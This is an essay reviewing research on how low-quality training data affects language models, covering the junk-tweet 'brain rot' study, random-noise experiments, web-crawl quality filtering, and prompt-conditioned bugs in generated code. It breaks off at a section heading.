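Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took a million public Twitter posts and defined junk in two ways. Under their popularity rule, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no likes or other responses. Under their content rule, GPT-4o-mini classified conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait and boastful lifestyle posts as junk, and accurate, thoughtful or educational posts as control. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

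The team further trained four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of junk and control tweets. Each mixture had about 1.2 million tokens, and each model was trained on it three times. The team then briefly instruction-tuned these models and a baseline copy that had not been trained on tweets. Instruction tuning is training on example requests and answers.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The science test uses hard school-level multiple-choice questions, and the model had to write out its reasoning. The long-context score is an average over 13 tasks that involve finding information in about 4,000 tokens of text.

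| Share of junk | Science, popularity rule | Science, content rule | Long context, popularity rule | Long context, content rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 |
| No tweets | 77.2 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 |

Under the popularity rule, scores fell steadily as the share of junk rose. The paper's abstract also reports a drop from 83.7 to 52.3, but that is for only one of the 13 long-context tasks, finding the most common words in a long list. The average across all 13 fell by 19 points. Under the content rule, a mixture with 80% junk harmed these scores about as little as one with no junk, and only pure junk made a clear difference.

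Under the popularity rule, replacing control tweets with junk also lowered the other three models' scores on the science questions: Qwen2.5 7B fell from 88.0 to 83.5, Qwen3 4B from 90.3 to 86.4 and Qwen2.5 0.5B from 38.1 to 31.4. The decline in all four models is some evidence of a general effect, but Llama's drop was more than twice as large as any other.

Xing and colleagues summarise the results for the four models as an effect size, which is the average difference between junk and control divided by the spread of the scores. They report effects above 0.3 on reasoning and long-context tasks. On the science questions, the spread between models is about 25 points, mainly because the smallest model scores so low. The effect size therefore depends a good deal on which four models the team chose.

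The paper's personality results are much less stable. Llama's score for psychopathy on a multiple-choice questionnaire rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on popular junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control tweets. Qwen3 4B's score fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after training on the same junk.

Fortune (2025) reported the study as evidence that AI models can suffer the same "brain rot" as people who consume too much poor online content. But the revised paper's subtitle describes it as a pilot study, and the paper limits its findings to Twitter text and the models tested.

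### Clean text also did harm

Llama's score on the science questions fell from 77.2 without any tweets to 72.1 after training on the control tweets, which were supposed to be good. The revised paper adds comparisons with randomly picked tweets and with C4, a large public collection of cleaned web pages, to help separate the effect of junk from the effect of further training in general. The amount of text and the training method were the same each time.

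| Llama 3 8B, further trained on | Science, with reasoning | Long context | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on short, popular tweets lowered Llama's score on the science questions by 20 points, and training on clean web pages from C4 lowered it by almost 11, so about half of the 20-point loss could come from further training of any kind. Random tweets lowered this score no more than C4 did. The loss on long-context tasks is much more specific to tweets, because the short, popular ones lowered that score by 23 points and C4 lowered it by less than 4.

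The size of the junk effect on the science questions also depends on the control. It is 15 points relative to long, unpopular tweets but 9 relative to C4. Xing and colleagues don't report repeated runs of each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) offer an explanation for why clean text can do harm. They find that what a model forgets during further training depends on which tokens the new text lacks. When a token never appears, training keeps lowering its probability and nothing raises it again. Changing only how the training algorithm updates the model's output layer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings; training was unstable in the eighth. A collection of about a million tokens will omit many rare ones, whether it consists of tweets or web pages. This could explain why all the new text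 did some harm, but probably not why junk did more, since Xing and colleagues found that the junk tweets had about as varied a vocabulary as the control tweets.

The damage also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. At a tenth of the usual rate, Llama scored 87.6 on the long-context test after training on popular junk and 91.9 after training on control tweets. At ten times the usual rate, the scores were 11.6 and 40.3. Llama scored lower after junk than after control tweets at every rate, which supports the main claim, but a developer who used a lower rate would have seen a much smaller effect.

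A much larger model declined almost as much. After training on popular junk, Llama 3 70B fell from 57.8 to 52.7 on the science questions when it answered without writing out its reasoning, while the 8B model fell from 47.5 to 41.6. Xing and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't prevent the damage. But they report no control run for the 70B model, so its drop may not be specific to junk.

### Missing reasoning and partial recovery

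Junk did much less harm when Llama answered the science questions directly. It scored 46.2 after training on control tweets and 41.6 after training on popular junk, a drop of about 5 points instead of 15. The two formats may not be strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that junk damaged the model's ability to reason in writing more than its knowledge of science.

The wrong answers support the same conclusion. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort them by type of failure. One type, which the paper calls thought-skipping, covers answers with no reasoning, answers with no plan, and answers that skip a planned step. In an example of the last kind, the model plans to identify candidate elements and compare their weights, but it names hydrogen and carbon and then answers without comparing them.

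Most of the thought-skipping consisted of answering without any reasoning. After training on popular junk, Llama got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and about 75% of those answers (roughly 375) contained no reasoning. About 1% skipped a step in a plan. After training on tweets selected only for being short, it got 402 wrong, and about 30% of those answers (roughly 120) contained no reasoning. These shares depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels. In the paper's main analysis, which allows several labels per answer, the share without reasoning is above 70% for every model covered.

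Tweets usually state a conclusion without the steps that led to it. A model trained to continue such text should learn to finish quickly, and Xing and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. But tweet length alone doesn't account for the whole effect. On the science questions, the difference between junk and control was 10 points when the team selected tweets only by length, and almost 17 when they selected only by popularity. Length mattered more on the long-context test.

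Nobody knows why popular tweets harm reasoning more than unpopular ones. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because only 5% of the popular junk tweets were exact duplicates, compared with 14% of the control tweets. The junk tweets were angrier and more negative, and contained more insults. The researchers consider these features possible causes but haven't tested them separately.

They also tried to repair the damaged model. GPT-4o-mini criticised the model's answers and the model revised them. After six rounds, thought-skipping fell to about the baseline rate. This doesn't prove that the model had kept the ability, because the critic also pointed out factual and logical errors. When the model criticised its own answers, it made even more mistakes.

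The team increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. This helped somewhat, but the best repaired model regained only about 3 of the 20 points it had lost on the science questions, leaving it 17 points below the baseline. On the long-context test, it regained about 14 of the 23 points it had lost.

Further training on clean web pages helped less than instruction tuning did. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage persists, but this part of their evidence is weak because the web pages came from C4, which had lowered an undamaged model's score on the science questions to 66.6. One can't expect the same training to bring a damaged model back to 77.2.

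### Random tokens in half the answers

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on about 9 billion tokens of web text. In the most extreme run, they replaced half of the tokens the model had to predict with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The test loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they call a modest increase.

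The experiment was milder than "half the tokens corrupted" suggests. Random tokens replaced only the tokens the model was trained to predict, so the text it read before each prediction was always intact. On a garbled web page, that context would be garbled too. Peng and Jin also doubled the total amount of training, so that the model saw as many correct answers as it would have without noise. This let them test whether noise does harm in itself, apart from displacing good text. In a separate set of runs with a fixed amount of training, the loss rose slightly more, to 3.65.

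Peng and Jin's explanation is that random errors cancel out. Training changes the weights after each batch of examples, using the average of the adjustments computed from each example. Peng and Jin measured these adjustments in an untrained GPT-2. Those from correct examples tended to point in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.52 on a scale where 1 means identical. Those from corrupted examples were practically unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.001. When half the answers were random, doubling the batch from four examples to eight made the combined adjustment from correct examples 1.9 times as large, but the combined adjustment from corrupted examples only 1.5 times as large.

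This averaging needs large batches. With half the answers corrupted, training failed at the normal batch size, and the team had to make the batches twelve times as large.

### Whether the increase is modest

The noise doubled the model's perplexity on clean text, from about 18 to about 36. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. Because loss is a logarithm, the same change can look modest when given as a rise in loss from 2.87 to 3.59.

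But a model that had learned everything perfectly would show almost the same increase. Half of the answers in training were random, and the model couldn't tell in advance which ones. Its best strategy was to predict

½ × (probability in real text) + ½ × (1/50,257)

for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The second term is tiny, so the model gives nearly every plausible token half the probability it deserves. Halving a probability adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The observed increase was 0.72.

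If a share e of the answers is random, then by the same reasoning the increase should be about −ln(1 − e). Peng and Jin don't make this calculation, but it fits the results of their runs with a fixed amount of training fairly well.

| Share of random answers | Predicted increase in loss | Observed increase |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 23% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

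The remainder is an estimate of what the model failed to learn. In the run that kept exposure to clean text constant, it was about 0.03, or a 3% rise in perplexity, so "modest" fairly describes the damage to what GPT-2 knew about English.

At temperature 1, where the software samples from the model's probabilities as they are, about half the tokens this model writes would be random. Suppose a model trained on clean text gives "be" a probability of 90% after "to be or not to". The model trained on noise would give it about 45% and spread half of its probability thinly over the whole vocabulary. "Be" would still be the most probable token, so the model would usually write sensible text if it always took the most probable token. The earlier mixture formula applies here, with a noise source that has a weight of 50% and makes errors that a low temperature removes.

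The same calculation casts doubt on a broader claim in the paper. Peng and Jin also trained a model to generate small images from labels, and it seemed far more fragile than GPT-2. When half the training labels were wrong, only 41% of its images matched the requested label, down from 94%. They attribute the difference between the models to how much information each receives, since a label contains far less than a passage of text. But much of the apparent difference may come from the choice of test, because the image model had to generate samples, while GPT-2 only had its loss measured. A model that learned the mislabeled data perfectly would also have produced the wrong kind of image about half the time.

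In an earlier study, *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found even less harm from random tokens. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch, but added the random tokens as separate stretches of gibberish. When these made up 20% of the training text, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. If the noise had been scattered through real sentences, the formula above would give an increase of 0.22, or about 8% of Peng and Jin's baseline loss. The harm was probably smaller because gibberish is easy to recognise from the tokens before it, so the model can predict noise there and keep its normal predictions for real text.

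### Errors that follow a pattern

Random tokens are the easiest kind of error to average out, so Peng and Jin also tested systematic errors, first in text. They trained models to translate English into German and to summarise news articles. They then replaced up to half of the correct outputs with a barely trained model's poor translations and incomplete summaries.

| Share of flawed outputs | Translation, test loss | Summaries, test loss |
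|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.55 | 3.39 |
| 33% | 3.08 | 3.80 |
| 50% | 3.35 | 3.99 |

Perplexity rose from about 13 to 29 on translation and from about 30 to 54 on summarisation. Peng and Jin conclude that longer inputs protect a model, because an article contains much more information than a sentence. They may be right, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. These runs also kept the total amount of training fixed, so flawed examples replaced good ones. Neither task had a run with random errors, so we can't tell from these figures whether systematic errors in text are worse than random ones.

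Peng and Jin made that comparison in their image experiments. They trained a classifier to sort small pictures into ten categories and gave it two kinds of wrong labels. Random errors could be any of the nine other categories, while systematic errors always used the next category on the list, so all mislabelled pictures from the same category got the same wrong label.

| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, systematic errors |
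|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 94% |
| 23% | 90% | 91% |
| 33% | 89% | 88% |
| 50% | 85% | 41% |

When up to a third of the labels were wrong, it made little difference whether the errors were random or consistent. Consistent errors caused a collapse at 50%, where the right label and the single wrong one were equally common, so the training data favoured neither. Random errors at the same rate did not, because each wrong label made up less than 6% of the total and the right one was still by far the most common. We would expect the same result from majority voting among sources, and from Krestnikov's finding that small models favour the truth over scattered errors but not over one consistent false rule.

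Web pages that omit the final-sale clause contain this kind of systematic error, so they would do the most harm once they were as common as the pages that include it.

### Why both results can be true

Unlike noise in Peng and Jin's sense, popular tweets contain patterns a model can learn. Thousands of them share the same features, such as being short and giving no reasons, so the adjustments a model makes when training on them should add up instead of cancelling. This would explain how a few million tokens could change the behaviour of a model that had already learned from trillions, while hundreds of billions of random answers did little lasting harm to GPT-2. Nobody has measured the adjustments for tweets, so this part of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

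The two studies also differ in what else the model was trained on. Throughout its training, GPT-2 received as many correct answers as it would have without the noise. In the pure-junk runs, Llama was trained only on junk until the instruction tuning, so no ordinary text reinforced what it had already learned. Under the content rule, a mix with 20% good tweets prevented nearly all of the harm to the science score. The pure-junk results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a developer adds some social media posts to a large and varied collection.

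Finally, the studies measured different things. For GPT-2, Peng and Jin report only the loss, averaged over every token of ordinary web text. A model could stop writing out its reasoning without changing that average much, because few web pages contain worked answers to science questions. Xing and colleagues measured performance on tasks, where leaving out the reasoning can make the whole answer wrong.

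Of the three teams, only Ru and colleagues compared loss with task scores for random noise. They used their models' internal representations to classify texts, for example by topic or sentiment. Average accuracy was 71.3% with 20% random noise in the training text and 71.2% with clean text. They also tried noise drawn mostly from a narrow range of tokens, which is easier for a model to predict. It raised the loss less than fully random noise did, but accuracy fell to 69.8% with one type of classifier. With another type it was 71.1%, about the same as for clean text. So a lower loss doesn't guarantee better results on tasks, but the difference is too small and inconsistent to show that the more predictable noise is worse.

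A direct comparison would require training the same finished model further on ordinary text containing random tokens, then testing it on the science questions. Neither Xing and colleagues nor Peng and Jin did this. No independent team appears to have repeated the tweet experiment either, and its four models differed so much that a repeat on current models could find a much smaller effect.

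## Filtering the web crawl before training

Developers usually start with a copy of much of the web and discard most of it. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways to select training text, started with everything the archive had collected before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens. Its training set, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion. Such heavy filtering removes a lot of junk, but it can also remove the few pages that describe an exception to a rule.

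### From web page to training text

A program first extracts the text from a web page's code, ideally leaving out menus and advertisements. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes further cleaning at this stage, such as removing symbol-heavy text and repairing tables. If a shop lists the exceptions to its returns policy in a table, careless extraction can separate "swimwear" from "no returns".

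Simple rules then discard pages that don't look like usable text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto measured how much of a random sample of the crawl remained after each of three rules was applied alone, and after each of two complete pipelines.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Pages that a small classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
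| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | Pages with at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three rules and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | What remains of RefinedWeb after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The common-words rule uses a list of eight words. A page that said only "Final sale: no refunds. Faulty items: full refund." would contain none of them, so the rule would discard it, though an ordinary policy page would pass.

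Deduplication removes copies and often near copies. Two shops that adapted the same template might have policies that differ only in the clause about swimwear, and a program looking for near copies could drop one of them. Duplicates probably explain why DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 1.6% of the full crawl, since a larger pool contains more of them.

### How a classifier scores quality

The last step in this pipeline is a quality classifier. *DataComp-LM* uses a fastText model, a very small program that scores a document by the words in it. The model learns to distinguish good examples from a random sample of web pages. The good examples are synthetic requests and answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, and questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with their top-rated answers. The team kept only Reddit posts with at least three comments and a best answer that had scored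 5 or more. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the good examples are mostly questions with answers, unlike the encyclopedias and books that earlier classifiers used. Training takes little data by the standards of the field; for *GneissWeb* (2025), a similar collection, the developers used 400,000 documents, half of them good examples.

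FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of the FineWeb collection, relies on a language model's judgement of educational quality. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated some pages from 0 to 5, and a classifier applies that standard to the rest. Neither step checks whether a page is true.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what a classifier's score measures. If the classifier were perfect and had seen equal numbers of both kinds of example, its score for a document x would be

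score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is how common documents like x are among the good examples, and p_web(x) is how common they are in the crawl. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly explanations make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the crawl, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the crawl. The explanations score 0.67 and the physics problems 0.91. Documents score higher when similar ones are rare in the crawl, so the filter ranks the physics problems higher even though the good examples contain ten times as many explanations.

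The developer then chooses a threshold and keeps, say, the top 10%. A stricter threshold raises the average score but leaves less text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset of 1.3 trillion tokens. A developer who wanted to train on 10 trillion tokens could use FineWeb without repeating a page, but would have to go through FineWeb-Edu nearly eight times.

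### Quality filters and test scores

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to test the effects of such choices. For the results below, they filtered C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, with a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model. They then fine-tuned each model and tested it on sets of questions. The figures are percentage changes relative to the model trained on all of C4. Contrast sets are questions that someone has edited slightly, usually so that the right answer changes.

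| Training text | Share kept | All questions | Books | Biomedicine | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lowest scorers | 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.1 |
| Stricter | 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | +4.9 |
| Stricter still | 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +6.8 |
| Strictest | 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +4.2 |
| Without the highest scorers | 73% | −3.1 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −6.4 |

The mildest filter gave the best average score, and even the strictest, which discarded more than half of the text, did slightly better than no filter. Filtering lowered scores on questions about books and raised them on questions about biomedicine, even though the classifier gives high scores to books and low ones to biomedical text.

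Quality filtering also made the models produce more toxic (profane, insulting or threatening) text. One likely reason is that books score high on quality and contain a lot of strong language and sexual content. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-scoring text also made the models' output more toxic.

Filtering out toxic text directly had the opposite effects. The models produced less of it, but they got worse at recognising it and at answering unrelated questions. The strictest toxicity filter kept 61% of the text and lowered the average score on questions by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues say this may be due to the loss of training data. But the strictest quality filter removed even more text and still improved the average, so what a filter removes must matter as well as how much.

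The two large collections of 2024 made strict classifiers common. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared them by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 13.8 across 12 tests, compared with 11.8 for models trained on FineWeb pages with an educational rating of 4 or 5, and 8.8 for those trained on pages rated 0 or 1. The scores are low because the models are small. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens did better on eight tasks when a newer filter selected the text than when it was selected at random.

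### Removing bad pages or imitating good ones

The obvious explanation for these gains is that a classifier finds web pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. They selected the text from a collection of 32 trillion tokens so that even a strict filter would leave enough to train on without repetition.

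Stricter filters generally improved accuracy on a test of easy school science questions. They did not consistently make the models better at predicting the good examples, as would be expected if the models were learning to imitate them. For most sets of good examples, the loss on those examples fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

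The researchers then split one set of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the top group kept falling, while the loss on the bottom group rose sharply. This is expected from the scoring formula, which assigns low scores to good examples that look like ordinary web pages. A different method, which selects web text to match the whole set of good examples, did lower the loss on that set. But when the good examples were a general collection of instructions and answers, models trained on text selected by this method did worse on the science questions than models trained on text selected by the classifier.

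They also report that text chosen by a classifier can be better than the good examples it learned from, with an accuracy of 53.8% compared with 50.1%. No existing set of good examples was large enough to train on, so their "good" set was the top 20% of the web collection, chosen by a first classifier. They compared it with the top 1% chosen by a second classifier that had learned from that set. The experiment is therefore close to a comparison between a loose filter and a strict one. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because they had already found that stricter filters tend to give higher scores.

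The evidence against imitation is good, but the evidence that the gains come from removing bad pages is more indirect. Accuracy often kept rising at strict filter settings, after the obvious rubbish had presumably gone. Nait Saada and colleagues also test quality by checking whether a model trained on the clean text predicts even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. Text with fewer scrambled documents mostly passed this test, but text with higher classifier scores did not pass consistently. The researchers conclude that a classifier mainly brings the training text closer to what the benchmarks cover.

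Classifiers can also learn irrelevant features. One classifier, trained with short documents as its good examples, learned to favour short web pages. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also used shorter web pages as the contrasting examples. A bias like this would lower the score of a long policy with many exceptions.

### When an unfiltered crawl wins

Mohri and colleagues question whether large models need filtered training data. They took random samples of the crawl, filtered each one, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered versions for as long as further training helped. Because the samples were small, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, the models were trained on the same text many times.

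On the smallest sample, the unfiltered text initially gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions in the earlier table, and this happened sooner with larger models. With the smallest model, it never beat most of the filtered versions. The researchers measured loss on three collections of relatively clean text, including FineWeb-Edu, so training on the unfiltered crawl gave a lower loss even on educational pages.

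Unfiltered text has the advantage because there is more of it. RefinedWeb's rules left about 87 million tokens of the smallest sample, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline left only about 14 million, which a large model soon exhausts. To check whether this made the comparison unfair, the researchers gave the DCLM-Baseline version 100 million tokens, but the unfiltered text still did better with enough training.

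Unfiltered text took longer to overtake RefinedWeb when the training sample was larger. With a model of one billion parameters, it did so after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. With a model of 80 million parameters, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

From this pattern, the researchers estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token crawl would beat training on RefinedWeb once a run used about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. They made the estimate in two ways, one assuming four passes over the crawl and the other assuming 600 training tokens per parameter. The usual rule of thumb is that the number of operations equals six times the parameters times the tokens. By that rule,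 the first method implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters, and the second implies one with about 17 trillion that goes over the crawl some 40 times. Either is a long extrapolation from a model of 7 billion parameters, even though the researchers' measurements fit their curves closely.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nait Saada and colleagues always had more text than they could use, so filtering only determined which part the model trained on. Mohri and colleagues trained until they ran out of new text, at which point a mediocre new page helps more than another pass over a good one. They agree that filtering still matters when computing power is the bottleneck, and they estimate that it will be for years when training on the whole crawl.

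### What a corrupted document costs

*Scaling Laws Revisited* puts the trade between quality and quantity into a formula. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, and Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman add a term for quality:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is their quality, which ranges from just above 0 to 1. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from experiments. A larger γ means poor text does more harm.

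Researchers trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality, three times each. They defined quality as the share of documents left unchanged, and replaced half of the tokens in the other documents with random ones. At a quality of 0.5, about a quarter of all tokens were therefore random. The best fit had β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401. It predicts a loss of about 3.83 for a billion clean tokens, and 3.96 if half of the documents are corrupted.

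The paper's formula does not support its conclusion that the effective amount of text shrinks more slowly than its quality. This conclusion rests on γ being below 1, but the comparison depends on γ divided by β, because D^β × Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β. That ratio is 1.01, so corrupting half the documents cuts the effective amount of text by about half, meaning the corrupted documents neither helped nor harmed the language model. The conclusion does hold for a second experiment, on translation, where the ratio was about 0.69 and text with half its documents corrupted was worth about 62% as much as clean text.

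These figures imply that a filter that removed exactly the corrupted half of the text would leave the model's loss almost unchanged, since it would double Q and halve D. It would also halve the computing power needed for training. This fits both sides of the dispute, because the filter would make training more efficient without adding anything the unfiltered text lacked. The formula can't identify which real web pages are worthless, though, and the researchers kept model size fixed, so their results don't test the claim that larger models are less affected by noise.

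Besides wasting computing power, noise can make training fail. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and inserted random tokens into clean text. In some runs the loss rose sharply and didn't recover, which never happened in 20 runs on clean text at each size. The most harmful noise used only five different tokens, a little like the long codes of digits and letters found on some technical pages. Deeper models were more likely to fail, and one with 35 layers failed in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were noise. These models lacked a normalisation step that other developers use to stabilise training, so the rates may not apply to models that have it. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that larger models are always more robust.

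Developers can also try to make the model more tolerant of noise instead of cleaning the text further. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained a one-billion-parameter model on 65 million meaningless but patterned tokens generated by small random networks. They then trained it on noisy web text, and it needed up to 49% fewer tokens to reach the final loss of a model without this warm-up. In a smaller model, a warm-up on purely random tokens made little difference, so the patterns seem to matter. The models warmed up on patterned tokens gradually learned to attend less to one corrupted token when processing another.

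### Exceptions that a filter removes

None of these studies measures whether a model gives the same answer on repeated runs, and none tests rules with nested exceptions. They report the loss, average benchmark scores, or both, which reveal little about rare cases. Suppose one token in 100,000 is part of an exception to a rule, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens from 2 to 8. The model could then barely predict them, but the average loss would rise by only 0.00006 as a result, far too little to notice.

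The contrast sets in Longpre and colleagues' study come closest to a test of edge cases, since a small change to the question can reverse the answer. Quality filtering improved scores on these sets by 4% to 7%, and removing the text rated highest in quality lowered scores by 6%. This is some evidence that filtering helps models use details in the text they are given, but the contrast sets don't test whether a model has learned an exception that only a few web pages mention.

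An appendix to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives a simple theory of when a filter would help with such a fact. It assumes that a well-trained model gives each answer in proportion to how much of the relevant text supports it. If p is the share that supports the right answer, then after filtering the share is

p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

where r is the fraction of wrong text the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right text it keeps. The filter helps only if r is below 1.

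In the example of the undamaged final-sale jacket, suppose that 40% of the relevant pages give the right answer, "no refund". If a filter keeps 10% of those pages and 5% of the others, r is 0.5 and the right answer's share rises to 57%. If it keeps 5% of the right pages and 10% of the wrong ones, r is 2 and the share falls to 25%. The second case is plausible with a classifier trained on Reddit answers, because "You've got 30 days to bring it back" reads more like one of its good examples than the terms and conditions that contain the exception do.

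Some evidence suggests that classifiers discard useful text because of its form. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined unusual cases from a classifier built like DataComp-LM's and found that many documents it gave no chance of being high quality were well written and informative. The classifier may have learned to treat news articles as low quality, and perhaps anything else that wasn't a question with an answer. Longpre and colleagues found that academic papers, medical research and code scored low, and warned that narrow filters might remove a lot of specialised text. Guo and colleagues repeat the warning about rare documents, citing Longpre and colleagues, but add no new measurement.

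A looser filter may preserve more knowledge. According to *Every Activation Boosted*, the English web text selected for Ling 2.0 is five times as large as FineWeb-Edu and gave better results on tests of knowledge. The two collections also differ in how their developers cleaned and scored the pages, so size may not explain the better results.

Even a filter with no bias against exceptions would lose many of them. DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1% of the sampled crawl, or about 7% of the English text, since only 28.2% of the sample counted as English. If the pipeline had picked English pages at random, an exception stated on a single page would have had a 93% chance of being lost, and one stated on ten pages a 46% chance. A developer who could train on only that much text would lose just as many exceptions by sampling at random, so filtering causes the loss only when the developer could have used more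 of the crawl.

Filtering may make the remaining text easier to learn, as happened when Gu and colleagues discarded some of their biographies. It could likewise help a model learn the exceptions that remain, but the model would have no chance of learning the exceptions that were filtered out.

Mohri and colleagues checked whether the unfiltered crawl contradicts established facts. They searched it for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5-mini classify the pages. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The imbalance was nearly as large or larger in the other three subjects. These results are reassuring about textbook facts, but GPT-5-mini might well classify a help page that leaves out the final-sale clause as merely related, and related documents outnumbered supporting ones in all four subjects.

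Rewriting pages is an alternative to discarding them. Niklaus and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model to turn web pages into tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and lists of questions and answers. For each format, a mixture of the rewritten text and ordinary high-quality pages beat DCLM-Baseline by 0.5 to 1.5 points on their average of 12 tests. The quality of the pages they rewrote hardly mattered when the ordinary pages in the mixture were good enough, so rewriting could make use of pages that a classifier would reject. But a small model that condenses a returns policy into a list could drop the clause about faulty goods, and an average over 12 general tests wouldn't reveal the omission.

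## Buggy code in the prompt and in the training set

A returns policy that leaves out a clause can read as well as one that includes it, but anyone can run a program to see how it handles an edge case. Code therefore gives a clearer view of what determines whether a model trained on both good and bad work produces one or the other.

### A function that is wrong on one day

Suppose the shop accepts returns up to and including day 30, and a programmer writes this in Python:

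```
def can_return(days):
    return days < 30
```

The function should use `<=`, because `<` leaves out day 30. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. Tests for days 5, 29, 31 and 60 pass, and only a test for day 30 fails. Someone who picked eight test values at random between 0 and 60 would have about a one in eight chance of including day 30.

Empty lists cause similar trouble. A function that averages a list by dividing its sum by its length works on every list of numbers except an empty one, where it divides by zero. Errors like these can remain in code for years because the code works on nearly every input.

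### Inferring the author from the prompt

In the earlier mixture formula, the prompt sets the weight of each kind of source. Bugs in the prompt are evidence of a careless programmer, so they should make further bugs more likely.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Careful programmers wrote 70% of the functions in the training text and made a subtle mistake in 4% of them. Careless programmers wrote the other 30% and made a subtle mistake in 20% of theirs. A careless programmer is therefore five times as likely as a careful one to write a buggy function, so three buggy functions in the prompt multiply the odds that a careless programmer wrote it by 125.

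| Functions already in the prompt | Probability that the author is careless | Probability of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 8.8% |
| Three correct | 20% | 7.2% |
| Three buggy | 98% | 19.7% |

Correct functions only slightly change the odds that the author is careless, since careless programmers also get most functions right. The model writes more bugs in the last row because it is predicting what a different author would write.

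### The Codex experiment

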